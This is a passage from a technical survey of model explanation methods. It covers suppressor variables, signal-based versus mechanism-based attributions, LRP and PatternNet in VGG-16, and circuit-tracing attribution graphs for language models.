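Take a patient with y = 1 and ε = 0.5. The features are then x = (1.5, 0.5), and the score is 1. Three explanations of this score give three different lists:

| Explanation | Blood pressure | Age |
|---|---|---|
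| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient times input | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Signal | 1 | 0 |

The gradient shows that adding one unit to the age feature alone would lower the score by 1. Multiplying the gradient by the input shows that the recorded age lowers this patient's score by 0.5. The signal is the part of the patient's data that comes from the disease, and the age feature contains none of it.

Age is a suppressor variable here. It has no statistical association with the target, the quantity the model has to predict, but it improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) studies a less tidy version in which the second feature only correlates with the noise in the first. In one setting, the correlation is 0.8 and the noise has a variance of 0.8 in the first feature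 and 0.5 in the second. Using both features instead of only the first raises the best classifier's accuracy from about 87% to about 97%. The best classifier that uses both gives the first feature a weight of 0.70 and the suppressor a weight of −0.71, which is slightly larger in magnitude.

### Why the weights cannot show the signal

The weights have to keep the signal and cancel the distractor, and cancelling the distractor largely determines their direction. If the age feature used a different scale, so that x₂ = 2ε, the best weights would become (1, −0.5), although the signal would still be entirely in blood pressure.

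The signal can also move while the weights stay the same. Consider a second dataset:

x₁ = ε

x₂ = ε − y

The best model is again x₁ − x₂, but now all the information about y is in the second feature. Someone who has only the model sees the same function in both cases, so they need data to find out which feature carries the signal, however many queries they run. In a third dataset where the two features are independent of each other and equally variable, the same model would combine two separate pieces of information, and its pattern would be (0.5, −0.5).

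Weights are a better guide to the signal when features do not share noise. Kindermans and colleagues point out that no choice of weights can cancel unshared noise, so the smallest weights that recover y point in the direction of the signal. Their measurements on a large image network suggest that this case is unusual. Beyond the first layer, the neurons' weights captured the signal hardly better than random directions did.

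Some brain researchers routinely convert weights into patterns. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* (2026) predicts behaviour from the connections between brain regions. It reports the covariance between each connection and the predicted score instead of the model's weights, and justifies this with a two-feature example much like the one above.

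### Function, signal and attribution

Kindermans and colleagues distinguish between function, signal and attribution. In this model, the weights define the function. In a nonlinear model, the gradient approximates it near the instance. They use "attribution" more narrowly than usual, to mean the amount that each part of the signal contributes to the output. For feature j, this is w_j · a_j · y, which gives (1, 0) for the patient.

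Gradient times input looks like an attribution in the narrow sense, but it multiplies the weights by the whole input, distractor included:

(1.5, −0.5) = (1, 0) + (0.5, −0.5)

The second term comes from the distractor. Its two entries cancel in the total, so the list still adds up to the score, but each feature's number includes noise that has no effect on the output.

Surrogates, like other mechanism-based explanations, describe the function. LIME's coefficients for a linear model are proportional to the model's own, at least under simplified sampling, so LIME marks age as important. This happens because LIME changes x₂ while leaving x₁ alone, which produces patients whose blood pressure does not fit their age, and the score of such patients does depend on x₂.

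Other methods that alter features separately give similar results. If both features have an average of zero, Kernel SHAP returns (1.5, −0.5). For Anchors, suppose that f labels a patient "ill" when the score is positive, and that y and ε both follow a standard bell curve. If a rule fixes only x₁ = 1.5 and the software redraws x₂ independently, the label stays the same 93% of the time. This is below the usual 95% threshold, so the anchor also needs a condition on age. The smallest change that brings the patient to the decision boundary also changes both features, from (1.5, 0.5) to (1, 1).

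Poor fit doesn't cause this, since a linear surrogate can match the model exactly, with an R² of 1 and perfect stability, and still give age a weight of −1. The model predicts worse without age, so tests that delete a feature and measure the loss in performance would confirm that age matters. Wilming and colleagues prove this for their version of the example, which means that methods can score better on a common test of explanations by marking suppressors as important.

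### Which methods give the suppressor a zero

For the same example, Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for about a dozen methods. Gradients, LIME, Integrated Gradients, counterfactual explanations, permutation importance and both common versions of Shapley values give the suppressor a nonzero value. It gets exactly zero from the pattern and from two methods that average the model's output over all real cases with a given value of the feature. These three methods all use the correlations in the data.

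A method that uses the correlations can still give age a nonzero value, as conditional Shapley values do. If y and ε again follow standard bell curves, the expected score given only the patient's blood pressure of 1.5 is 0.75, since on average half of any deviation is due to age. Given only the age, the expected score is the overall average, 0. With both features, the score is 1. Blood pressure therefore adds 0.75 when it is considered first and 1 when it is considered second, which averages to 0.875. Age adds 0 when it is considered first and 0.25 when it is considered second, because it is informative once the blood pressure is known, and its average is 0.125.

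A Shapley method based on R² assigns the suppressor a value of zero if it calculates R² for every subset of features using the full model's weights, but not if it trains a new model for each subset.

### Benchmarks with a known signal

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, tested explanation methods on synthetic images with a known signal. They generated 100 datasets, each with 1,000 images of 8 by 8 pixels in two classes. The signal was a blob in the upper left corner and another in the lower left. A distractor unrelated to the class covered the upper left and upper right corners, and correlated noise covered the whole image. A good classifier therefore had to use the upper right corner to remove the distractor from the upper left.

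The researchers trained linear classifiers, which were almost perfectly accurate at the strongest signal level, and scored each method on whether it ranked the signal pixels above the others, with 1 being perfect and 0.5 being chance. LIME's median score levelled off at about 0.6 even when the signal was strong. A version of SHAP that allows for correlated features did moderately well, and Anchors did poorly. The pattern and the neural-network methods built on it came close to 1. LIME and Anchors gave the upper right corner about as much importance as the upper left, although the upper right contains no class information.

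This score penalises omitted pixels, which put Anchors at a disadvantage because its rules include few pixels. A second score that mostly ignores omissions narrowed the gap but produced a similar ranking.

The pattern also had an advantage because the benchmark's correct answer is the quantity the pattern estimates. The results show which methods find the pixels related to the class, but not that LIME described the classifier wrongly, since the classifier did rely on the upper right corner.

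The best methods' maps for a single image were hardly local explanations, because they closely resembled the map for the whole dataset and barely resembled the image itself. This is unavoidable in a linear model, where the pattern is the same for every input and only its size changes with the score.

### Nonlinear benchmarks

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) extended the test to nonlinear problems. Its 64-by-64-pixel images contain T-shaped and L-shaped figures made of four blocks. It has four tasks, one of them linear, and three kinds of background, with 40,000 images for each combination. In one nonlinear task, the figures appear in random positions and rotations. In another, called XOR, every image contains both figures, each either brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they match. Smoothing the background noise creates suppressors, because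 pixels beside a figure then share some of their noise with the pixels inside it.

Clark and colleagues applied 16 methods, including LIME and SHAP, to three types of model. Popular methods often did not do significantly better than random maps or simple edge detectors, which ignore the model. Explanations for the same task differed greatly between model types.

The XOR task exposes a problem with the benchmark's standard. Each figure is bright half the time in both classes, so no single pixel has a statistical association with the class. A strict reading of the standard would make every pixel unimportant. Clark and colleagues avoid this by also accepting features that are related to the class "by construction", which requires knowing how the data were generated.

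Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, developed a way to turn a surrogate into a signal-based explanation. Their method, PatternLocal, has four steps:

1. Fit a linear surrogate with LIME or Kernel SHAP and keep its coefficients w.
2. Take real training examples and weight them by their closeness to the instance.
3. Compute the surrogate's output ỹ = w · x for each example.
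4. Give feature j the value Cov(x_j, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ), where λ is a small penalty that steadies the estimate.

Step 4 uses the surrogate's output instead of the true label because an explanation based on the label would describe the task rather than the model.

Gjølbye and colleagues illustrate the method with three features:

x₁ = s₁ + d

x₂ = s₂ − d

x₃ = d

The class depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign, and x₃ is a suppressor. The best score, (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), equals s₁s₂, and its gradient is (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂). At s₁ = 2 and s₂ = −1, the gradient is (−1, 2, 3), so the suppressor has the largest weight of all. PatternLocal replaces this weight with a value proportional to

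Cov(x₃, ỹ) = Var(d) · (w₁ − w₂ + w₃) = Var(d) · (−1 − 2 + 3) = 0

This derivation uses the correlations of the whole dataset, although Gjølbye and colleagues present it as valid for any kernel that treats all directions alike. Weighting examples by closeness weakens those correlations. As a Gaussian kernel narrows, the suppressor's value moves away from zero, and with a very narrow kernel PatternLocal returns the surrogate's coefficients, up to a common factor. Removing suppressors therefore makes the explanation somewhat less local.

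In tests with a neural network on the XAI-TRIS images, PatternLocal clearly beat all the other methods on the XOR task. It also clearly beat them on the task with moving figures, except when the background noise was smooth. In that case it still beat the other explanation methods but did no better than edge detectors, and sometimes worse. On brain scans with artificial lesions, its maps appeared to match the lesions better than LIME's. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned every method's settings against the known signal on separate images, which nobody could do in a real application. PatternLocal also needs training examples near the instance, and the same part must mean the same thing in each of them, which is true of standardised medical scans but often not of ordinary photographs.

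Another study suggests that some methods mainly follow what is conspicuous in an image. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs in photographs, some with a translucent watermark. The watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in one training set, on half of each in a second, and on none in a third. The network trained on the first set clearly used the watermark, since its performance score fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the class.

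Clark and colleagues then measured how much importance five methods for explaining neural networks gave to the watermarked area. Whether the test image had a watermark accounted for more than 45% of the variation in this measure, while how watermarks were related to the class during training accounted for at most 3%. The methods strongly highlighted the watermark even for the network that had never encountered one during training. Such an explanation doesn't show what the network learned about watermarks, but it may still describe the network's behavior correctly. That network's score fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test images had watermarks, so the watermarks did affect its output. The study did not include LIME.

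### What "important" should mean

Haufe and colleagues argue that a method should call a feature important only if it is statistically associated with the target, a requirement they name the statistical association property. Their main argument is that people already read explanations this way. A doctor who learns that age was important for a diagnosis will assume that age and the disease are related. If the doctor knows they are not, he or she will probably conclude that the model is faulty, although it may be the best possible model. A researcher looking for new disease markers would make the same assumption and waste time investigating age.

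The argument also applies to discrimination. In the two-feature model, the weight of −1 on age makes the score independent of age, but a regulator who finds this weight may suspect that the model discriminates by age. If the regulator had the feature removed, the model would rely on blood pressure alone, and its scores would rise with age.

The opposing view is that an explanation of a model should describe the model. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) do not discuss suppressors, but they defend attributions that follow the model's behaviour when that behaviour is what people want explained. They compare the two versions of Shapley values in the example of income and job grade above. They call the version that draws missing values from the whole dataset "interventional" and true to the model. They call the conditional version, which shares credit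 among correlated features, "observational" and true to the data. They consider the interventional version better for most uses of explanations.

In one example, researchers used a bank's model of loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, replaced up to ten of them with their average values, and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. The risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. This result was almost certain in advance, because a feature's interventional value in a linear model is exactly the change in score from setting that feature to its average. But it shows that an applicant who wants a different decision from this model needs to know what the model responds to.

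For scientific discovery, Chen and colleagues prefer the observational values. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a sparse linear model to predict it. The observational values recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional values did, because a sparse model tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. They got much the same benefit from the interventional values by training a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. That took seconds, compared with six hours for the observational calculation.

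The interventional values are 1.5 for blood pressure and −0.5 for age. Giving age a value of zero would misdescribe this model. The patient's score falls if a clerk enters too high an age, and a zero would hide this weakness. The observational values, 0.875 for blood pressure and 0.125 for age, do not meet Haufe and colleagues' requirement either, so an explanation can be "true to the data" in Chen and colleagues' sense without identifying the signal.

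The two sides consider different changes. When a clerk mistypes an age, x₂ changes but x₁ does not, so the score changes. When a patient is actually older, both features rise and the score stays the same. Across real patients, the model's output is unrelated to age, so Haufe and colleagues question whether the model "uses" age in any ordinary sense. Both sides have the facts right, and the right choice depends on which kind of change the reader cares about.

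Haufe and colleagues claim that the common purposes of explanation all require a statistical association. This seems too strong. They mention a developer who wants to know every feature the model uses so that the others can be removed, and an explanation for that purpose must include suppressors. Their case is much stronger for doctors and scientists, who rarely care how a model responds to inconsistent records.

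The requirement is also only a minimum, because it determines which features may count as important but not how important each one is. Real suppressors seldom have exactly zero association with the target, and one with a faint association would pass the test even if the model used it almost entirely to cancel noise. Wilming and colleagues accept that no one knows what the correct importance value would be in such a case.

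### Adding the causal structure

Checking each feature's association with the target separately removes suppressors, but it also misses features that matter only in combination. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, illustrate this with a target that is the product of two independent features. If each feature is −1 or 1 with equal probability, neither alone is informative about the product, but together they determine it. (The paper prints the values as 0 and 1, for which each feature alone would be informative.) Considering features together includes suppressors again, and Martin and Haufe argue that only causal knowledge can resolve this problem.

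They use a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The measured glucose is

G = 85 + 0.4 · C + 40 · Y + U

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, Y is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for others, and U is random noise. In this simulated population, 15% have diabetes, and breakfast has no influence on who does. Now take a glucose reading of 130. After a breakfast with 20 grams of carbohydrate, the probability of diabetes is about 99%. After one with 100 grams, it is below 0.1%, because the breakfast accounts for the high reading. Observational Shapley values therefore give a large breakfast a negative value, as if it protected against diabetes.

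Statisticians call this collider bias. Glucose is a collider, a variable with two causes, and knowing its value creates an association between those causes that does not otherwise exist. Martin and Haufe's remedy, cc-Shapley, keeps the Shapley formula but treats the other features as if they were set from outside rather than observed, which cuts them off from their usual causes. A glucose value set by an experimenter is no evidence about breakfast or diabetes, so breakfast gets a score of zero. When breakfast is the feature being set, knowing it still helps in judging the glucose reading, and cc-Shapley credits this benefit to glucose.

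Martin and Haufe prove that cc-Shapley always gives a feature a value of zero if the causal graph implies that the feature is independent of the target. Unlike a check of single features, cc-Shapley still identifies the two features in the product example. It can also correct the sign of an informative feature's value. In another simulation, a high body mass index raised the risk of diabetes, but once blood sugar was among the features, it counted as evidence against the disease under observational Shapley values and in favour under cc-Shapley.

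cc-Shapley requires a causal graph, which people seldom have and generally cannot derive from data alone. Martin and Haufe also assume no hidden common causes, and their method trains two models for every feature and every subset of the others. It does not suit images, where a given pixel has no fixed meaning. Most importantly, cc-Shapley explains the target rather than a particular classifier. The models it trains only estimate relationships in the data, so it cannot show that a bank's or hospital's existing model has learned something wrong.

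### Which question each explanation answers

The results below are for the patient with x = (1.5, 0.5), where y and ε again follow independent standard bell curves. The last row assumes that x₂ is a cause of x₁.

| Explanation | Question it answers | Blood pressure, age | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism-based: gradient, or a linear surrogate fitted to the feature values | How does the score respond if one recorded value changes and the others stay the same? | 1, −1 | The model |
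| Mechanism-based: gradient times input, interventional Shapley values | How does the score change if an average value replaces this one? | 1.5, −0.5 | The model and the averages |
| Observational Shapley values | How much does learning this value change the score one would expect? | 0.875, 0.125 | The model and the correlations in the data |
| Signal-based: pattern, PatternLocal with a wide kernel | Which part of the input varies with what the model detects? | 1, 0 | The model and real examples |
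| Causal: cc-Shapley | How informative is this feature about the target when someone sets the others from outside? | 0.875, 0 | Data and a causal graph, but not the model |

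## How each kind of explanation is read out of a neural network

Besides querying a neural network, someone who has its weights can calculate backwards from the score to the input, record the values in every layer, and change values in the middle of a calculation. This greatly reduces the computation needed for some explanations and can reveal intermediate steps that queries don't show. But finding the signal also takes data, as the example of blood pressure and age showed.

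### The gradient as a very local surrogate

Suppose an analyst makes copies of a photograph with a little noise in every pixel and fits a linear surrogate to the scores. As the noise shrinks, the surrogate's coefficients approach the gradient, provided the score changes smoothly around the photograph. The coefficient of one feature approaches the limit of

[f(x + h) − f(x)] / h

as h, the change in that feature, goes to zero. Estimating this for every feature takes one query per feature and one for the original, or about 150,000 queries for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. With the weights, a single backward pass through the network computes all the values exactly.

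In a typical image network, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a rectifier (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron is "on" if its value was positive. As long as the same neurons stay on, the whole network is one linear model, and its coefficients are

gradient = W₁ᵀM₁ · W₂ᵀM₂ · … · v

W₁ and W₂ hold the weights of the first and second layers. M₁ and M₂ set every inactive neuron to zero, and v selects the class. The computer works through the product from right to left, starting at the last layer and ending at the first.

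This calculation passes back through every layer, so analysts can also modify the backward pass. Several methods do this to get from the function to the signal.

### Two ways back through a rectifier

Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus introduced DeConvNet in 2014 to show what in an image had caused a neuron to respond. Guided BackProp followed in the same year. Both use the same backward pass as the gradient and differ from it only at the rectifiers. The gradient lets a value through if the neuron was on during the forward pass. DeConvNet ignores the forward pass and lets a value through if it is positive on the way back. Guided BackProp requires both:

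| Neuron's value going forward | Value arriving on the way back | Gradient | DeConvNet | Guided BackProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the negative values produces much crisper pictures than the plain gradient. But a linear model has no rectifiers, so both methods simply return its weights. For the patient with high blood pressure, they give (1, −1), although the signal is (1, 0). Kindermans and colleagues conclude that neither method can be relied on to find the signal in a deep network, since both fail in the simplest one.

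### PatternNet: directions learned from data

PatternNet, the alternative that Kindermans and colleagues propose, explains an image by running the usual backward pass with each neuron's pattern in place of its weights. A neuron's pattern is the direction in which its inputs move when its output changes. PatternNet calculates these patterns beforehand by running many training images through the network and recording each neuron's inputs and output.

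Rectifiers complicate the calculation. A negative output becomes zero anyway, so a neuron's weights have to cancel the distractor only when the output is positive. Kindermans and colleagues therefore estimate a separate pattern for positive outputs:

a₊ = (E₊[xy] − E₊[x] · E[y]) / (w · E₊[xy] − w · E₊[x] · E[y])

Here x is the neuron's input, w its weights and y its output before the rectifier. E averages over all images, and E₊ averages over those that give a positive output. The numerator measures how the inputs vary with the output, and the denominator scales the pattern so that w · a₊ = 1. For a purely linear relation, the formula gives the ordinary pattern, so PatternNet gives the correct result in the blood pressure example.

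### Dividing the score among the inputs

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) produces an attribution instead of a picture of the signal. It divides the output score among the neurons of the layer below, then divides each neuron's share among its inputs, and continues down to the pixels. In the basic form of LRP, each input's share is proportional to its value times its weight. For networks with only linear layers, rectifiers and max-pooling (which passes on the largest of several values), the result equals the gradient times the input.

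Kindermans and colleagues show that each rule for dividing a score implies an assumption about the signal. The attribution is the assumed signal multiplied by the weights. For the patient with features (1.5, 0.5) and a score of 1, three assumptions lead to these results:

| Assumed signal | Estimate of the signal | Attribution to blood pressure, age |
|---|---|---|
| The whole input, as in basic LRP | (1.5, 0.5) | 1.5, −0.5 |
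| The part of the input along the weights | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5, 0.5 |
| The pattern, as in PatternAttribution | (1, 0) | 1, 0 |

Every row adds up to the score of 1, as would infinitely many other estimates, so a correct total is no evidence that an attribution has found the signal. PatternAttribution, the companion method to PatternNet, uses the pattern for positive outputs. In the backward pass, it multiplies each weight by the corresponding entry of the pattern.

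Another common version of LRP divides the score only among inputs with positive contributions. This patient's contributions are 1.5 and −0.5, so blood pressure gets the whole score, which happens to be right. For a younger patient with the same disease effect and the features (0.5, −0.5), both contributions are 0.5, so age wrongly gets half the score.

### Tests on VGG-16

Kindermans and colleagues tested their methods on VGG-16, a network with 16 layers of weights that sorts photographs into the classes of the ImageNet collection. For each neuron, they subtracted the estimated signal from the input and looked for the weighted sum of the remainder that best predicted the neuron's output:

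quality = 1 − (highest correlation between the output and a weighted sum of the remainder)

If the estimate contains the whole signal, the remainder predicts nothing and the quality is 1. The learned patterns scored much higher than the weights. In the convolutional layers, which apply the same weights across the whole image, the ordinary pattern and the pattern for positive outputs scored about equally well in all but one layer. In the three dense layers at the end, the pattern for positive outputs scored best. Kindermans and colleagues designed the patterns to do well on this measure, so the result mainly confirms that patterns learned on training images also fit the 50,000 test images.

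A second test used the entire network. The researchers cut each image into patches of 9 by 9 pixels and ranked them by attribution. Starting with the highest-ranked, they replaced up to 100 patches with their mean colour and recorded how quickly the probability of the original class fell. Random order did worst, followed by the ordinary pattern, the weights and the whole input, while PatternAttribution did best by a large margin. The ordinary pattern solves the linear example perfectly but did worse here than the weights, so success on a linear model doesn't guarantee success on a deep one.

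Learning the patterns took three to four hours on four GPUs. After that, each explanation costs no more than a gradient.

### Backward rules that ignore the later layers

The last layers of a network determine which class it predicts, so an explanation should change when those layers change. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) replaced the weights of VGG-16 with random numbers, one layer at a time from the last to the first. The saliency maps from Guided BackProp, DeConvNet, PatternAttribution and several versions of LRP hardly changed, even with some of the convolutional layers randomized. The same methods also produced nearly identical maps for different classes. In one photograph, the positive-only version of LRP highlighted almost the same pixels for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel".

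Sixt and colleagues trace the failure of positive-only LRP to the lack of negative numbers. Suppose every layer has two neurons, A and B. On the way back, A passes 70% of its relevance to the A below it and 30% to the B below it, while B passes on 40% and 60%. The explanation for "cat" starts with everything in A, and the explanation for "dog" starts with everything in B:

| Layers passed on the way back | "Cat": share in A, B | "Dog": share in A, B |
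|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.57, 0.43 | 0.57, 0.43 |

Each layer mixes the shares and reduces the difference between the classes to 30% of what it was. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, repeatedly multiplying a vector by matrices without negative entries makes it converge toward the same direction, whatever the starting vector. They also fed different random values into the backward pass and compared the results. For nearly all the modified rules, the cosine similarity reached at least 0.99.

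Gradients and basic LRP avoid the problem because their matrices contain negative numbers. DeepLIFT, which passes back differences from a reference input, also avoids it because it lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT failed like the others. LIME and SHAP are unaffected because they query the complete model.

PatternNet fails for a different reason. Its patterns lean towards the direction in which a layer's inputs vary most, so the backward pass soon follows that direction regardless of the class. A map that is the same for "cat" and "dog" can't show what supported either class. Sixt and colleagues concede that following this direction may be desirable if it is the direction of the signal, but VGG-16 has to detect different signals for different classes. For PatternAttribution, they have no proof, only measurements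 on one set of patterns.

PatternAttribution nevertheless did best on the patch test, possibly because most ImageNet photographs show only one kind of object. A map that outlines whatever object is present will find the right patches even if it doesn't depend on the class. Sixt and colleagues suggest that researchers didn't notice the problem earlier because most images in common collections show only one kind of object.

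### From the input to the steps in between

All these methods produce a map of the input. Another approach describes the network's intermediate steps, and researchers have developed it furthest for language models. Most language models are transformers, which keep a long list of numbers for each token and update it layer by layer. Attention layers move information between tokens. Small networks between the attention layers, called multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), process each token's list separately. A single MLP neuron usually responds to several unrelated things, so a diagram of neurons would be hard to read.

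Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, instead build an attribution graph out of more readable parts. The graph explains why a model produced one particular token after one particular prompt:

1. **Train a replacement for the MLPs.** A transcoder is a network that learns to reproduce the MLPs' outputs using a very large set of features, few of which are active at once. Its training penalises both errors and the number of active features. People label a feature, for example "Texas", by looking at the texts that activate it most. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues prefer, the cross-layer transcoder, a feature in one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers.
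2. **Hold attention fixed.** Run the original model on the prompt and record how strongly each token draws on each earlier one. The replacement uses these attention patterns as constants, along with the factors that the model uses to rescale its numbers.
3. **Add error terms.** At every layer and token, add the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's version. The result is the local replacement model, which matches the original on this prompt.
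4. **Trace the effects.** With attention and rescaling fixed, each feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error terms. The contribution of feature s to feature t is the activation of s times the slope of t's input with respect to s.
5. **Prune and group.** Remove the parts that contribute little to the output, directly or through others, and combine features with similar roles by hand.

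Suppose the "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a slope of 0.5 towards a feature that promotes the word "Austin". The arrow between them then has a size of 4 × 0.5 = 2. If the "say a capital" feature contributes 1.5 and the error terms contribute −0.2, the total input to the "Austin" feature is 3.3.

Each arrow's value is a gradient times an input, calculated between two points inside the network. So a feature that only cancels noise in another feature can have a large arrow, just as age had a large weight.

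The graph is also a local approximation. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the local replacement model behaves like the original only on the given input, because the error terms are specific to that input. Unlike LIME's surrogate, it matches the original model exactly on that input, but this match is not evidence that the transcoders are good. A transcoder that returned only zeros would match just as well, since the error terms would then supply the whole output of every MLP.

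### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in 2024. The model answered "Austin" to the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is".

A word-level surrogate for the probability of "Austin" would probably give "Dallas" and "capital" large positive coefficients. But these coefficients would look much the same whether the model had inferred that Dallas is in Texas or had memorised that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin". "Texas" can't appear in the explanation because it isn't in the prompt.

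In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The Texas features combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use both routes at once.

Lindsey and colleagues checked the graph by changing features in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model's answers became other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the answers were no longer capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the answer became "Sacramento". Deleting words from the original prompt could not have tested the intermediate step in this way.

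The surrogate method has an advantage too, because it runs the complete model on every altered prompt, so its results include the effects of any changes in attention. An attribution graph leaves out changes in attention, which sometimes makes it nearly useless. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model when World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced the answer "B" to features that were active on the correct option, but it didn't show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because that step depended on attention. Deleting words could at least have shown whether the answer depended on "1945" and "World War II".

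Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to explain attention patterns. This is harder because attention depends on pairs of features, one at each of two tokens, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, propose another way to divide attention into readable components, but they say the field still lacks tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token.

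### How much of the model a graph accounts for

Ameisen and colleagues tested the replacement by leaving out the error terms and letting attention vary. They used an 18-layer research model and a transcoder with 10 million features. The replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. The test included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, to exclude easy cases.

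Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error terms, which nobody can interpret:

- **The replacement score** is the share of influence on the output that can be traced through features all the way back to the prompt.
- **The completeness score** gives partial credit. It measures how much of the input to the graph's important parts comes from features and tokens instead of error terms.

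For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the research model completed with "telephone", the graph scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.37 and 0.78. Pruning removes further parts of the graph. For a prompt about an acronym, the default setting left 55 parts and a completeness score of 0.70, while a milder setting left 236 parts and a score of 0.87.

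Larger models are harder to approximate with transcoders. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and a reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the research model. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers. Their method fixes the total number of active features per token but lets the number in each layer vary. It left 27% of the variation in the MLP outputs unexplained, compared with 32% for the type of transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues used, and produced more complete graphs. In the hardest middle layers, the unexplained share was still close to 40% or higher.

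The graph can leave an important part of the model's computation unexplained. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in scrambled spelling, the model refused. Almost everything in the graph at the scrambled words was an error term, so they couldn't trace how the model had recognised the request as harmful. The graphs also leave out inactive features. If a model answers a question because something has switched off its "can't answer" features, the standard graph doesn't show those features.

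Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published, including the one about Dallas, are successes, so they are not a typical sample.

### Testing the arrows

An accurate transcoder can still compute its outputs differently from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested for this by switching off features in the original and measuring how later features responded. Across 20 prompts, the rank correlation between the influence the graph predicted and the actual effect was 0.72.

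A broader test applied the same changes to the original model and to the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew with each further layer, and the sizes of the effects diverged more than their directions. A graph is therefore more reliable for neighbouring steps than for a long chain.

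These tests are easier to pass than they appear. The researchers held attention fixed during the interventions, which makes a direct arrow between two features almost certain to pass. It is more informative to check whether the effect continues to later features and the answer. To visibly change the answer, the researchers often had to push features to a negative multiple of their usual activation instead of switching them off. They also usually chose the range of layers where the intervention had the largest effect.

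Claude 3.5 Haiku solved 36 + 59 along parallel paths, some estimating the sum's rough size and another computing its last digit. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model output 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the ones place. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have produced 92, but the model output 91.

### The cost of a graph

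LIME needs no preparation, while an attribution graph needs a transcoder trained for the particular model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one would take about 210 hours on one H100 GPU for the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, and about 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version. Many graphs can share one transcoder, but someone still has to interpret each graph. Anthropic has released tools that reduce the work for small open models such as Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b.

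*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a version of Gemma 3 that processes images as well as text. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to image generators, which turn noise into a picture over many steps. Each DifFRACT graph explains only one feature at one position and one step, so explaining a whole picture would take a great many graphs.

### Several mechanisms for the same evidence

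Two transcoders can produce different explanations of the same model. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in the first layer. The shorter version is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it may hide something real. It leaves out how Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other over several layers in the longer version.

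Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that interventions alone don't settle such questions. An intervention can show that a feature matters without showing what it does. A weak effect is also ambiguous, because later parts of a network sometimes compensate for a missing one.

Two explanations fit the Dallas example. The model may look up the capital of Texas, or the Texas features may promote every Texan place name while the "say a capital" features promote every capital, making Austin the most likely answer because both sets of features promote it. Swapping Texas for California leads to "Sacramento" in either case. Hu and colleagues recommend deriving predictions on which the rival explanations differ. Here, a researcher could suppress "say a capital" and check whether the Texas features still make "Houston" more likely. They should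 if the answer comes from the overlap between the two sets of promoted words, but not if the Texas features only serve to look up a capital.

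## What people can do with local explanations

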